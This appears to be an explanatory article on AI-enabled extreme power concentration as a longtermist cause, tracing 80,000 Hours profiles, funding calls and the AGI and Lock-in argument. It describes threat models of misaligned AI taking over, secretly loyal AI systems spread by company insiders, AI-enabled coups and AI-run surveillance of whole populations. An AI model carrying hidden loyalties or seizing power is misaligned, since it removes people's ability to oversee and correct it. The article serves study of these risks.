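# AI-enabled power concentration as a longtermist priority

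## What extreme power concentration means

Extreme power concentration is a possible result of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in which a small group of humans gains lasting, unchecked power over nearly everyone else. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, have done the most to identify it as a distinct problem. They had long worried that powerful AI would escape human control, and more recently they have worried that it would stay under the control of very few people. The standard introduction is *Extreme power concentration*, which the researcher Rose Hadshar wrote in 2025 for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. It is one of the charity's problem profiles, which assess how pressing world problems are.

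### Longtermism and permanent dystopia

The usual argument for longtermism is that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people alive now can affect how those later lives go. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defends the first claim in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Precipice* (2020). He argues that if a life counted for 1% less for each year it lies in the future, an older brother would matter more than his younger brother, even if both lived equally long and equally well. In support of the second claim, he points out that a mammal species typically lasts around a million years, that humanity is about 200,000 years old, and that Earth should stay habitable for roughly another 500 million to a billion years.

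Later generations will probably be richer and more capable than this one, but Ord argues that some losses are irrevocable, so we cannot leave every problem to them. This is why longtermists care so much about whether a bad state of affairs would last. A tyranny that falls after forty years is a horror for everyone under it, but longtermists have a special reason to make preventing a tyranny a top priority only if it would not fall.

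In *The precipice* (2020), Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning the value of the best futures realistically within reach. The three kinds are extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

Nobody has to die for that. The population might even be large and long-lived, but it has lost any way to choose something else. Longtermists call this lock-in, meaning that a regime or a set of values becomes very likely to last for an extremely long time. If the regime is totalitarian and global, they call it stable totalitarianism. Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of their people want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence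 and argument to work out where money and labour do the most good). Rule by a small group fits the kind that only some want, which he calls enforced and which most readers will know from Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. It could drift toward the kind that most people want if the rulers decided what everyone read and heard.

Some philosophers hold the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not in itself good. They could accept a peaceful end of humanity and still dread a permanent dystopia. A review of Ord's *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues on these grounds that more ethical views support avoiding dystopia than support reducing existential risk as a whole. The review adds that dystopia seems to make up a larger share of the risk from AI than of other existential risks.

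That agreement holds only if the concentration of power causes misery, though. 80,000 Hours grants that a ruling few might keep everyone else richer than today's richest people. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would have little reason to object to such a world on grounds of suffering. They would have to object that humanity had missed better futures, or that it is unjust for everyone else to have no say.

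### Why obedient AI leaves the danger in place

Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment. An AI system is intent-aligned when it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is good for others. The principal is the person or body whose instructions or interests the system serves. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained the idea by comparing such a system to a human assistant who does their best for a boss. An assistant who buys apples when the boss would have preferred oranges is still aligned, because they were trying to get what the boss wanted but did not know the boss's preference. Christiano acknowledged that this definition is narrow, since it covers only the problem of getting the system to try and leaves out the question of what the right thing to do is.

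A president who has decided not to leave office could ask a perfectly obedient AI system which generals would refuse an order to dissolve parliament, and get an accurate list. He could then ask for names to replace them, round-the-clock monitoring of the opposition, and a fleet of drones to guard the palace instead of soldiers who might change sides. The system would be aligned by Christiano's test, since it would never misunderstand him or pursue a scheme of its own, but the country would still lose its democracy. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia", and suggests that the worst futures may come from obedient systems in fanatical hands rather than from misaligned ones.

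Success at alignment could even make such a president bolder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators now depend on other people to use force and run the state. Those people can refuse. In an AI-enabled coup, an illegitimate seizure of state power, AI does work that once needed many human helpers, and the plotters will want to be sure that it does what they ask. 80,000 Hours lists doubt about this as one reason power might stay spread out, since people hungry for power may hold back from using AI that could turn on them. Good alignment research removes that doubt. The research is still worth doing, because without it AI might pursue aims that no human chose, but it does not determine who controls the AI.

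An AI system's principal, the party it obeys, could be a court or an agency under legal limits, and designers could rank the law above any instruction. The dangerous case is a singular loyalty, where the system puts one person or small group above the law and all other claims. This loyalty could be open, or it could be a secret loyalty, which somebody has built in and hidden from the system's users and overseers.

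Another way out would be value alignment, which means giving systems good aims of their own instead of making them obey someone. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment*, a post on the research discussion site Alignment Forum, rates that as the better goal. It still predicts that the leaders of projects to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) will probably choose obedience, which looks easier and safer in the short term. *Intent alignment without moral alignment* argues that whoever operates an obedient system may get to choose the values that steer the world indefinitely. Both posts are arguments about what developers and rulers would do, and there is no past case to check them against.

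### Four outcomes that people confuse

In an AI takeover, AI systems that do not share human aims gain control over humanity, and everyone loses, including the people who built the systems. Christiano's stock example, from a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, is a system whose long-run goal is a great many paperclips, while humanity wants to flourish.

In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain control over humanity or a leading state, by a coup or by some quieter method. The AI does what those people ask, whereas in an AI takeover it pursues its own goals. The two might look much alike to the public, and Davidson and colleagues describe AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as closely analogous threats.

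Gradual disempowerment can happen without any human or AI plotting to seize power. People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them, often for sensible commercial reasons. The process might leave a few owners in charge, or no human at all.

Extreme power concentration also differs from ordinary inequality and monopoly. Hadshar notes that the world is already very unequal: over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, and the three richest men are worth around $1 trillion. Yet over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company has revenue equal to even 1% of world GDP. Walmart has the largest, at $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes payments to suppliers, which GDP does not double-count. A monopolist today still needs staff and has to deal with courts,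 tax inspectors and would-be rivals, whereas in the extreme case no such constraint holds the powerful back.

*New 80k problem profile*, the forum post in which Hadshar announced her article, describes extreme power concentration as huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else. The article itself uses a stricter definition, in which a small number of people have the power to make all of the important decisions about the future. Even a successful coup in Washington or Beijing would not meet the stricter definition by itself, because no government today makes all of those decisions, but it could still be a large step towards it.

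In a footnote to the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar writes that there is no clean distinction between humans concentrating power and AI systems doing so, that many scenarios will involve both, and that neither is obviously much worse. She focuses on humans because some dynamics are specific to them and because 80,000 Hours already covers the AI side in other profiles. She adds that her subject overlaps heavily with gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment also includes futures where no human holds power, while her definition also includes sudden power grabs by ambitious people.

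Her invented scenario shows this mixing. In 2029 a company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress becomes very rapid. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its core software. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council's systems subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its partner could seize the council outright but have no need to. Hidden bias in the software and gradual drift have turned a commercial lead into rule by a handful of people, without any single event recognisable as a coup.

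### How effective altruists rank causes

A problem can be real and still be a poor use of an extra person's career. Effective altruists compare causes by scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how little effort already goes into it) and solvability (how far more effort would get). Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, explains in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that an extra person has the greatest impact where a problem does well on all three. The reasoning fits in one product:

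good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The factors are scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order, and their units cancel. Neglectedness can change the result greatly. One more person adds over 3% to the labour of a field of 30 people, but about 0.003% to that of a field of 30,000.

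In 2016, 80,000 Hours scored focus areas on a scale where each two points stood for a factor of ten, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Risks from AI scored over six points higher than health in developing countries, which made them over a thousand times more promising by this measure. Such results are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and readers could take a quiz and vary the assumptions.

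Extreme power concentration has received only judgements, not scores of this kind. Hadshar calls the scale potentially very large. She knows of a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on it, and fewer who do so full time. She finds solvability hard to judge because hardly anyone has tried anything. She considers the problem among the most pressing in the world. In June 2026 the 80,000 Hours website listed it among the core problems and put gradual disempowerment under emerging priorities. The rating comes with unusually cautious advice that, for now, most people should bear the risk in mind but not work on it directly, since badly executed plans could backfire.

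How neglected the problem is depends on how strong one thinks existing checks on power are. Hadshar grants that many people in governments, the legal system, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general. If courts and elections would also restrain someone with an AI workforce, those people should be counted and the field is not small. The count falls to the few dozen people working specifically on AI-enabled power concentration if AI would let a ruler bypass such institutions.

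Besides 80,000 Hours, a few organisations come up often. Forethought is a research institute on AI strategy. Tom Davidson led its work on coups, and AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) introduces him as a senior research fellow there. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns and makes grants on large-scale risks from technology. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and makes its own grants. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is a much larger grantmaker and has long been the main funder of work on AI risk in effective altruism.

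### Where the views part

People in this debate disagree about how likely rule by a handful of people is, how long it would last, and what preventing it would put at risk. Hardly anyone defends it as good in itself. Dictators die and empires break up, so the longtermist case depends on some reason to think AI would change this. It also depends on somebody getting far enough ahead of everyone else, which might never happen if rivals catch up within months. Among people who accept both points, some expect a few plotters to seize power suddenly and others expect a slow loss of influence that nobody planned, and the remedies for one may do little about the other.

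A harder disagreement is about how extreme power concentration compares with AI takeover. A single well-run project would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, so some people have hoped for a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, or for a pivotal act, in which the first group with powerful AI takes one decisive action to stop others from building dangerous AI. Whether it makes sense to accept such concentrated power depends on whether rule by a few humans would be better or worse than rule by misaligned machines, and on whether those are the only choices.

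Government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company executive to seize power, but may make it easier for a government official to do so. Publishing a detailed account of how a coup would work could help someone carry one out. And since heads of state are among the most likely plotters, it is unclear whether effective altruists can work on this problem without taking sides in politics.

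## How it became a named priority, 2020 to 2026

Writers described the danger well before anybody ranked it highly. In "The totalitarian threat" (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a totalitarian government could come to rule the whole world and never fall. He mostly feared world government, according to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. People frightened by climate change or engineered pandemics might let their states unite and monitor everyone closely. With no freer country left for comparison, the regime would face little pressure to soften. Caplan therefore argued against merging nation-states into larger unions.

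Ten years later, Allan Dafoe connected the worry to AI. His *AI governance: A research agenda* (2018) treated robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. He warned that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power "away from publics, towards elites and especially leaders". 80,000 Hours placed a very similar problem in its top tier seven years later, so the main change was in the problem's priority, though the ideas also changed somewhat. The record inside 80,000 Hours starts in June 2020, when Arden Koehler drew up a list of problem areas beyond the charity's existing priorities.

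### From eternal dictators to AI companies

The subject got its own short profile on 23 September 2022, when 80,000 Hours published Benjamin Hilton's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. Hilton knew of nobody working on the problem full-time. The charity rated it "sometimes recommended", a label for problems where work could be among the best ways to improve the long-run future but where it knows of fewer good openings than in its top areas. Hilton discussed AI late in his argument, after world government, surveillance and lie detection. He wanted people to work on totalitarianism that AI might enable, but said he was not sure what that work would look like.

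He also thought Caplan's estimate of a 5% risk was much too high, because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not last forever. Yet Caplan's figure, as 80,000 Hours later quoted it, was for a world totalitarian government that emerges within a thousand years and lasts at least a thousand years. Such a government could still fall eventually, so they disagreed partly about how long a regime must last to count. A longtermist who cares about millions of years has reason to set a stricter standard than Caplan's.

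In 2024, 80,000 Hours published a much longer profile by Stephen Clare under the same title, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It broke the threat into three steps: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate all or a substantial part of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. AI was now central, and Clare observed that most plausible routes, and possibly all of them, make use of advanced AI. He still focused mainly on states, though. A dictatorship might conquer its rivals with better weapons, or a totalitarian movement might capture a great power or some future world government from within.

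80,000 Hours ranked the problem as an "emerging challenge", its term for a problem that may be extremely pressing but whose nature is unclear and whose solutions are underdeveloped. The charity said it kept the problem out of the top group because it seemed less likely than other catastrophes. Clare roughly calculated that the chance was below 1%, but he stressed how uncertain this was and invited readers to put in their own numbers.

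In April 2025, 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* listed several pathways, starting with insiders at a frontier AI company, who might spread secretly loyal systems through the economy and the army, or use powerful systems in-house to gather enough resources for a hostile takeover. Military coups came next, and then "autocratisation", in which political leaders, elected or not, use AI to entrench themselves. In this short profile, a power grab no longer required an ideology or a totalitarian state, and one person with enough computing power and a good enough model might manage it.

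Rose Hadshar's rewrite, *Extreme power concentration*, followed in December 2025. It kept power grabs, but as one of three routes to concentrated power. The other two were economic forces, which might make a few people so rich that they could bypass existing institutions, and "epistemic interference", which might leave everybody else unable to understand what was happening or to organise against it. The experts she consulted disagreed about which route matters most. 80,000 Hours now gave the problem its highest rating.

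The new title also sounds calmer. Hadshar advises people in the field to use less adversarial language, and gives the example that "power grabs" is a spicier phrase than "power concentration". Her advice may have influenced the title, but the wider scope would have called for a new one anyway.

In a little over three years, the problem rose from "sometimes recommended" to "highest priority", and its definition changed too. Clare defines totalitarianism by the complete, enforced subservience of the population to the state. If the executives of one AI company made every important decision on Earth while everyone else lived in luxury and said whatever they liked about it, that would plainly be extreme power concentration, but Clare would not call it totalitarianism. A dictator might instead entrench himself in one great power for ten thousand years while the other great powers stayed free. Clare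 counts this kind of case as totalitarianism, and suggests it may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. It would not meet Hadshar's strict definition of extreme power concentration, because people elsewhere would still make some of the important decisions.

A wider definition makes the outcome more likely even if no one's beliefs about the world have changed. The two profiles also use different methods: Clare multiplied guesses together, while Hadshar argues that some of the mechanisms, such as AI replacing human workers and one developer pulling far ahead, are "decently likely", and that the overall probability is high enough to be very concerning. Comparing the two assessments therefore doesn't show how much of the rise came from new evidence.

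The upgrade does not seem to have come from a clearer view of solutions either. Hadshar could not yet tell what works, and 80,000 Hours labels the depth of her profile "exploratory", as it did Hilton's. That would fit the old description of an emerging challenge, but 80,000 Hours still judged the problem big, neglected and likely enough to belong with the most pressing ones.

Gradual disempowerment stayed among the emerging priorities, which fits somewhat poorly with Hadshar's own uncertainty. In *New 80k problem profile* she wishes the field better understood the relative importance of three threats: power grabs, gradual disempowerment, and the "intelligence curse", in which governments live off AI revenue and lose their reason to look after citizens. If nobody knows which of these contributes most to extreme power concentration, the gap between the two rankings should not carry much weight.

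### What the funders offered and what they paid

In the summer of 2024, before 80,000 Hours had any profile on power grabs, the Future of Life Institute announced a grant programme of up to $4 million in its newsletter, *New $4 million grants program!*. Its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, invited non-profits, civil society groups and academics to apply for projects of up to three years. The institute expected most grants to be between $100,000 and $500,000, and eventually chose 13 projects.

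The institute defined the threat broadly, including surveillance states, corporate monopolies, control of the media, the hoarding of resources, and a scenario in which uncontrolled AI takes power and leaves no human in charge. It suggested that applicants work on topics ranging from publicly controlled AI to income redistribution. It warned that it would probably reject projects that equated "democratization" with making powerful models widely available, or that would transfer power to AI systems.

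The largest known award shows how far this range stretched. The Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation* page lists a recommended sum of $1,661,750, more than 40% of the programme's ceiling and over three times the top of the expected range. OpenMined is building a prototype system that lets news organisations, research institutions and other data owners keep control of their data and collect a payment each time an AI company's system queries it. This might well weaken the position of AI companies, but it would do little to stop a general from seizing power with an army of drones.

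Two smaller awards are closer to the concerns of the later profiles. The institute's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) page lists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, information control and military systems. Its *Formation Research* page lists $80,300 for an organisation that planned to forecast how likely different lock-in scenarios are and to build tests of whether an AI system makes them more likely.

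These three awards total $2,058,025. If the institute kept to its ceiling, the other ten projects shared at most $1,941,975, or under $200,000 each on average. They include a database of AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions by the news organisations CalMatters and The Markup, guidance for US agencies on antitrust cases that touch national security, and simulations at the Canadian research institute Mila that test defences against AI-driven manipulation. The Future of Life Institute describes the whole set as early efforts in what it hopes will become a robust field. According to its *2025 Grants* page, it also funded related work outside the call, including "Unmasking AI", an initiative on the relationship between big technology companies and governments.

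When Hadshar looked for public funding in September 2025, she knew of only one grantmaking round on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million programme that must be this one. She added that more funding was available privately. The $4 million is best read as an upper limit on the funding for a loosely related set of projects, and much less went to anything resembling coup prevention.

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area, did not include power concentration among the six subject areas in its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, open during 2024. Those areas were technical governance, policy development, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis with threat modelling. The closest reference was in a footnote on extreme risks, which said that very fast technological progress might disrupt global institutions or the "geopolitical balance of power".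 Open Philanthropy did mention people who deliberately misuse AI, and an applicant could have proposed a study of coups under threat modelling, but the request did not suggest the topic. Misaligned AI, by contrast, came first among the risks in that footnote and was the subject of much of the suggested reading.

Open Philanthropy also guessed that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI came to less than $200 million a year. If the Future of Life Institute had given out its $4 million in a single year, it would have been roughly 2% of that amount.

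By late 2025, at least one grantmaker at the renamed Coefficient Giving had written that the risk seemed "equal or greater" than that of AI takeover. The comment, a reply to Hadshar's announcement *New 80k problem profile*, also invited people with plans in the area to apply to the grantmaker's team for money to change careers. This is one staff member's opinion, and inviting applications is not the same as committing a budget, but the comment is notable because Coefficient Giving is the main funder of work on misaligned AI.

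Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million across all its causes in 2025, and named digital sentience and controls built into computer hardware as emerging fields that its AI team had helped develop that year. In 2026 it made the first large offer of funding specifically for this problem. Its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* listed twelve priority areas and set a deadline of 2 July. Typical initial grants would be $100,000 to $2 million a year for six to 18 months, with larger renewals possible. One such grant in each area would total $1.2 million to $24 million a year, so even a modest outcome could rival the Future of Life Institute's whole programme.

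The twelve areas include AI that follows the law, tests for secret loyalties, and oversight of autonomous weapons and of AI in government. Longview wanted proposals to focus tightly on extreme power concentration rather than on existing inequality or general AI safety and technology policy, so a payment system for data owners might not have qualified. It also excluded partisan proposals and attempts to influence elections.

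A separate track would pay individuals, typically for about three months, while they moved into the field. Longview Philanthropy had in mind former military officers, legal scholars, economists, civil servants and investigative journalists as well as AI researchers. Paying people to become specialists suggests that Longview did not expect to find enough of them already working in the field. Its page for the call lists no awards, so these sums show only what it offered.

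Funders outside longtermism give larger amounts to neighbouring problems. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* reports several $500,000 grants, including ones to the Center for Democracy and Technology, for its work on civil liberties, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which wants communities to have more power over AI. These grantees worry about who controls the technology, and some of their work would make a seizure of power harder. But they focus mostly on present harms and ordinary accountability, and few longtermists would count the $18 million as spending to prevent permanent rule by a handful of people.

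### How many people work on it

In 2022, Hilton knew of nobody working full-time on stable totalitarianism, and in 2024 Clare knew of nobody whose work focused on it entirely. Hadshar's profile at the end of 2025 gave a figure of a few dozen people. These counts suggest that the field grew from nothing in three years.

Some of that growth is real, since the coups report and the Future of Life Institute's projects did not exist in 2022. But the charity had also changed what it was counting, so the three figures cannot be used to calculate a growth rate. For example, a researcher who tests AI models for hidden loyalties could appear in Hadshar's count but would have been missing from Clare's, because they do not work entirely on stable totalitarianism.

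Estimates of spending on the wider field are far larger. Clare put annual spending on somewhat related work, such as defending democratic institutions, at $10 million to $100 million. He then considered whether to add a large fraction of NATO countries' military spending, which totalled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, since a totalitarian superpower would threaten all of them. Even one ten-thousandth of that total, $120 million, exceeds the top of his estimate. He answered that hardly any of these institutions are watching for the path that worried him, in which a technological breakthrough brings back large-scale conquest and makes it last. 80,000 Hours conceded that if even a small part of the money is well spent, one more person working on the problem matters a lot less.

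The grantmaker at Coefficient Giving hoped that by 2027 ten times as many people, or several hundred, would be doing useful work on the risk, and expected the first 50 to have a rough time. There is no later count to show whether the field is on track.

### Why the change came when it did

People in the field most often cite neglectedness as the reason for prioritising AI-enabled power concentration. *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the post in which a Longview programme officer launched the call for proposals, describes the problem as possibly among the "most important and neglected" that the world faces. 80,000 Hours says much the same. Neglectedness is a reasonable justification, but it explains the timing poorly because it was not new. Hilton already called the area highly neglected in 2022, when it was more neglected than it is now.

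As more people worked on misaligned AI, each extra person would have added less, so a problem that nobody had worked on could have looked better by comparison. Effective altruists are supposed to reason this way, and the Coefficient Giving grantmaker came close to doing so by doubting whether the historical focus on misalignment had "held up". The argument does not appear explicitly in any of the profiles or grant calls, so it remains an inference.

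Shorter timelines are a better-supported explanation, at least for the funding. Longview Philanthropy says that steps toward concentrated power that are hard to reverse could plausibly happen within five years. It cites progress on tasks that AI agents carry out alone and the possible automation of AI research, and it asks for projects that produce something useful within months. In its 2024 call, Open Philanthropy gave 15 years as an example of how soon AI could cause catastrophic harm. The two statements concern different outcomes, and Open Philanthropy's figure was an example rather than a forecast, but Longview is clearly working to a shorter timescale.

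Shorter timelines explain the rush to do something about AI, but not why this problem rose relative to the others. If powerful AI is coming soon, AI takeover and engineered pandemics become more urgent too. There must be another reason why part of that effort focused on the risk from dictators and chief executives.

Neither Hadshar nor Longview says that good news about alignment prompted the new priority, though optimism about alignment is a possible explanation, since the more reliably AI obeys, the more it matters who controls it. Hadshar still describes AI takeover as the charity's top-rated problem and uses its importance to help argue that power concentration matters, since the dynamics that could let misaligned AI seize power could also let the humans who control AI do so. On this reasoning, someone could become more worried about both risks at once.

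The best-documented cause is that a few people wrote down how AI-enabled power concentration could happen. 80,000 Hours says in a note to *AI-enabled power grabs* that the profile draws largely on the coups report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar. Hadshar then wrote the profile that replaced it. In her announcement, she says that the best work on power concentration so far is that report, the gradual disempowerment paper and the work on the intelligence curse, and that she tried to cover all three. Before this literature existed, the charity had Caplan's essay about world government and some general remarks about surveillance. The new work gave it named actors, steps and countermeasures, which are much easier to give career advice about.

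The ranking is also not independent of the research behind it. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, wrote the profile that recommends the problem. Davidson commented on it, as did Nora Ammann and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. Arden Koehler, who had drawn up the 2020 list, also helped. Such overlap is expected in a field of a few dozen people, and Hadshar warns readers not to treat her profile as a consensus view. Still, the top rating from 80,000 Hours and the enthusiasm of the researchers should count as roughly one piece of evidence rather than two.

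One obvious possible cause from outside the field was the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Anyone who had relied on company boards to restrain the people who build powerful AI had reason to reconsider. The Future of Life Institute announced its grants eight months later, in a newsletter that also reported its executive director's call for stronger whistleblower protections after allegations from OpenAI employees. The institute was therefore thinking about how AI companies govern themselves, but the grant call doesn't mention the board crisis and blames the "ungoverned acceleration" of AI development in general. The crisis is also an awkward explanation because the employees defeated the board through their bargaining power, which people in this field fear AI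 will remove.

The other possible cause is American politics after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. It cannot have started the trend, since the Future of Life Institute's call came out the summer before. The coups report appeared only three months into the new administration, and work on it had probably begun earlier. Politics may have hastened what came later. Longview's call, for example, asks for people to monitor the relationship between the US government and AI companies, "especially when pressure is applied", and for better oversight of domestic surveillance. But the concern was already present in 2018, when Dafoe warned that democracies would become vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding.

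Neither Longview nor 80,000 Hours gives American politics as a reason. 80,000 Hours says that its invented scenario, which includes American companies and a government council, is not meant to represent real actors. This silence is only weak evidence about whether American politics influenced them, because an organisation that wants people of every party to take the problem seriously has good reason not to name a sitting president.

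## Why AI could make a regime last indefinitely

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for 12. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, which is a long time for the people who live there but very short on a scale of millions of years. Going by this record, a group that seized power with AI would eventually lose it.

### What has ended regimes so far

The fullest argument that AI could break this pattern is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman first posted in October 2022. They examine four things that have brought governments down and ask whether each would still do so in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

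A regime that governed the whole world would have no foreign rivals to overthrow or unsettle it. Foreign intervention ended both Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" and the Aztec empire, which had lasted about a century when the Spanish and their native allies invaded. Foreign countries can also unsettle a regime without attacking it. Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier.

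Rulers also grow old and die, though some have tried to extend their lives. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, according to 80,000 Hours, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions in state funds on life extension. It is unclear how much longer regimes would last if their rulers didn't age. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden et al. cite, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, since most dictators may fall for other reasons while the few who die in office leave heirs who change course. If so, a cure for ageing would matter mainly to a ruler who had already removed the other threats to their power.

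New technology can change which values prevail. Farming brought large groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These shifts would stop once people had invented every major technology. They might stop much earlier if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention could let a rival overtake it.

Revolt is the remaining way a regime could fall. A revolt succeeds if the army and police join it or stand aside, or if the rebels win despite their opposition. AI systems that fight and administer loyally would remove the first possibility, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the rebels would remove the second.

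Finnveden and colleagues show with this list that past instability is weak evidence against future stability. But their answers on foreign intervention and new technology both rely on the strong assumption that the regime has no serious rivals.

### How a regime could preserve its goals

The argument that AI could make a regime last indefinitely assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but it doesn't require superintelligence. To last that long, a regime would have to store its goals, have them carried out faithfully, and fend off anyone who tried to stop it.

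Written constitutions store goals badly. We can read the Bible, but we can't ask the people who wrote it about a moral problem that arose last year. A regime with advanced AI could instead store a whole mind and ask it new questions. That mind could be a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that had spent years learning what the founders wanted. Finnveden and colleagues think one goal such a mind could hold is to always do what a particular group of humans would have wanted.

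Digital error correction would keep the stored mind from decaying. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of every piece of data, and each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year. A majority vote among the three fails only if at least two are corrupted in the same year, which has a probability of about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. With five copies, at least three must be corrupted, and the probability drops to about 10 × (1/1,000)³, or 1 in 100 million. Each year, the machines would overwrite corrupted copies with good ones so that errors don't accumulate. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. These calculations assume that copies fail independently, but a meteor that hits a data centre would corrupt every copy inside it, so the regime would also have to spread its copies across the Earth and eventually beyond it.

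All this keeps data intact, but not an AI system's motives. A system that runs a country for ten thousand years has to learn about things its makers never imagined. Human values seem to be connected to the rest of our thinking. If an AI system's values are like that, learning could change them even if the computer makes no errors.

The proposed remedy is to keep an unaltered copy of the original system and consult it. Suppose the founders ordered their AI to preserve democracy, and centuries later there are digital minds that can copy themselves a million times and want one vote per copy. The AI systems in charge by then have been learning and changing for so long that their interpretation of "democracy" is suspect. So the regime starts up the original, explains the situation and asks for a ruling.

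A fresh copy of the original AI has had no time for its values to drift, but someone has to brief it, and a slanted briefing could slant its ruling. To reduce this risk, the regime can run many such copies, give them the evidence and arguments in different orders, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them debate the case. For everyday work, it can reset its AI systems often and have less experienced copies supervise the ones that have learned the most.

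A vote among copies removes random drift, just as it removes corrupted data, but it can't correct a change that affects every copy in the same way, such as an argument that turns them all against the founders. According to the paper, a sufficiently cautious regime could keep its systems away from such arguments. If necessary, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress, so that even a creed that would not survive reflection could last because nobody was allowed to reflect on it.

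All of this depends on someone building AI that does what its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was unsolved when they wrote. They think a dominant regime would face an easier version of it, because human-level systems would be enough, no competitor would force it to hurry, and the systems' values would only need to be close to its own. If developers fail even at this easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

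### How it could hold off everyone else

The last part of the argument assumes a regime already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes cause global catastrophes mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power during that time. Strikes would not threaten the regime either, because loyal AI would do all the essential work.

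To deal with active opponents, the regime could in principle assign every person their own AI watcher. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, more than six times what the world economy produces per head. The scheme would therefore require cheaper chips or a much richer world. The paper cites estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Another decade at those rates would cut the annual cost per person to between about $300 and $15,000.

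Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go this far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

These claims are about what would be feasible, and the authors hardly discuss whether anyone would do it. They allow that almost nobody might choose to build an institution they could not later change, and that most people might come to agree about what is good if they thought for long enough. They also allow that stability might come about by default, without heroic effort, once technology stopped changing and rulers stopped dying. Their main claim concerns an institution that "a large majority of the world's economic and military powers" agree to set up. A small group that seized power would have to reach the same position without that agreement, and the paper doesn't explain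 how it could.

"AGI and Lock-in" calls its arguments about storage and defence "solid". It is less confident that AI systems can be given the right goals and kept to them, but judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. It is most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by stagnating. Leaving aside aliens, the paper judges it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and describes a probability of at least 20% as fairly robust. No experiment supports these estimates, and it is hard to imagine one that could.

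### MacAskill's value lock-in

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had made a related case a few months earlier in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), though he focused more on ideas than on institutions. In a passage that Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes, he compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when rival philosophies competed for influence. No worldview has yet won globally, so people can still change which ideas prevail, but new technology could end that. He calls what would follow "value lock-in", in which one ideology or set of values takes over and persists for an extremely long time.

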